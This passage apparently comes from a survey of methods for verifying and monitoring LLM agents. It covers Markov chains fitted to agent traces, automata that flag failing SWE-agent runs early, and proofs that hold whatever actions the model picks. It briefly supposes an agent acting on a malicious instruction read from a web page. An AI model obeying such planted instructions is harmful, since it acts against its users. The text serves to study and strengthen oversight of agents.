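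The choice of facts can also break the Markov property. An agent that has just read a malicious instruction on a web page may behave differently from one that hasn't, but both are in the same abstract state if the safety property does not mention web pages. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) addresses this kind of problem with TraceToChain, which fits a Markov chain to agent traces and checks how well the chain matches them. The chain ends in success or failure, and the method gives uncertainty estimates for its results.

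One fitted chain is enough to compute many quantities without new test runs. For example, if an agent succeeds with probability 0.08 at each step, fails with probability 0.02 and otherwise continues, it eventually succeeds with probability 0.8. Its chance of succeeding within ten steps is 0.8 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 0.52. If real agents become less likely to succeed the longer they work on a problem, this calculation will be wrong, and a goodness-of-fit test with enough traces should detect the mismatch.

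*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) learns finite state machines that describe the order in which an agent can perform actions. This is manageable because the agents in its datasets use between 6 and 42 kinds of action. The method predicts failure from how unusual a trace is compared with the learned machine. An online version flags failing runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent, before they finish, so an operator can stop them early. These predictions do not bound the probability of failure.

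The same work found that a single machine could reproduce the traces of four different language models on tau2-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. This suggests that the tools, tasks and prompts shape an agent's possible sequences of actions more than the language model does. An operator who replaces the language model might therefore be able to keep the states and transitions, but can't assume that the probabilities still hold, because two agents with the same possible paths can take a dangerous one at very different rates. After a model update, a cautious operator would treat the old counts as outdated and collect new traces before relying on the guarantee.

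*Toward Safe LLM Agents* also describes a method that does not require estimating the agent's probabilities. The verifier assumes the language model may choose any available action and checks every possible sequence of actions. If the surrounding software blocks payments until the user has logged in, a proof that no payment can precede login remains valid when the language model changes. The proof depends on the software enforcing that rule, and an operator cannot use it to determine how often the agent will complete its task.
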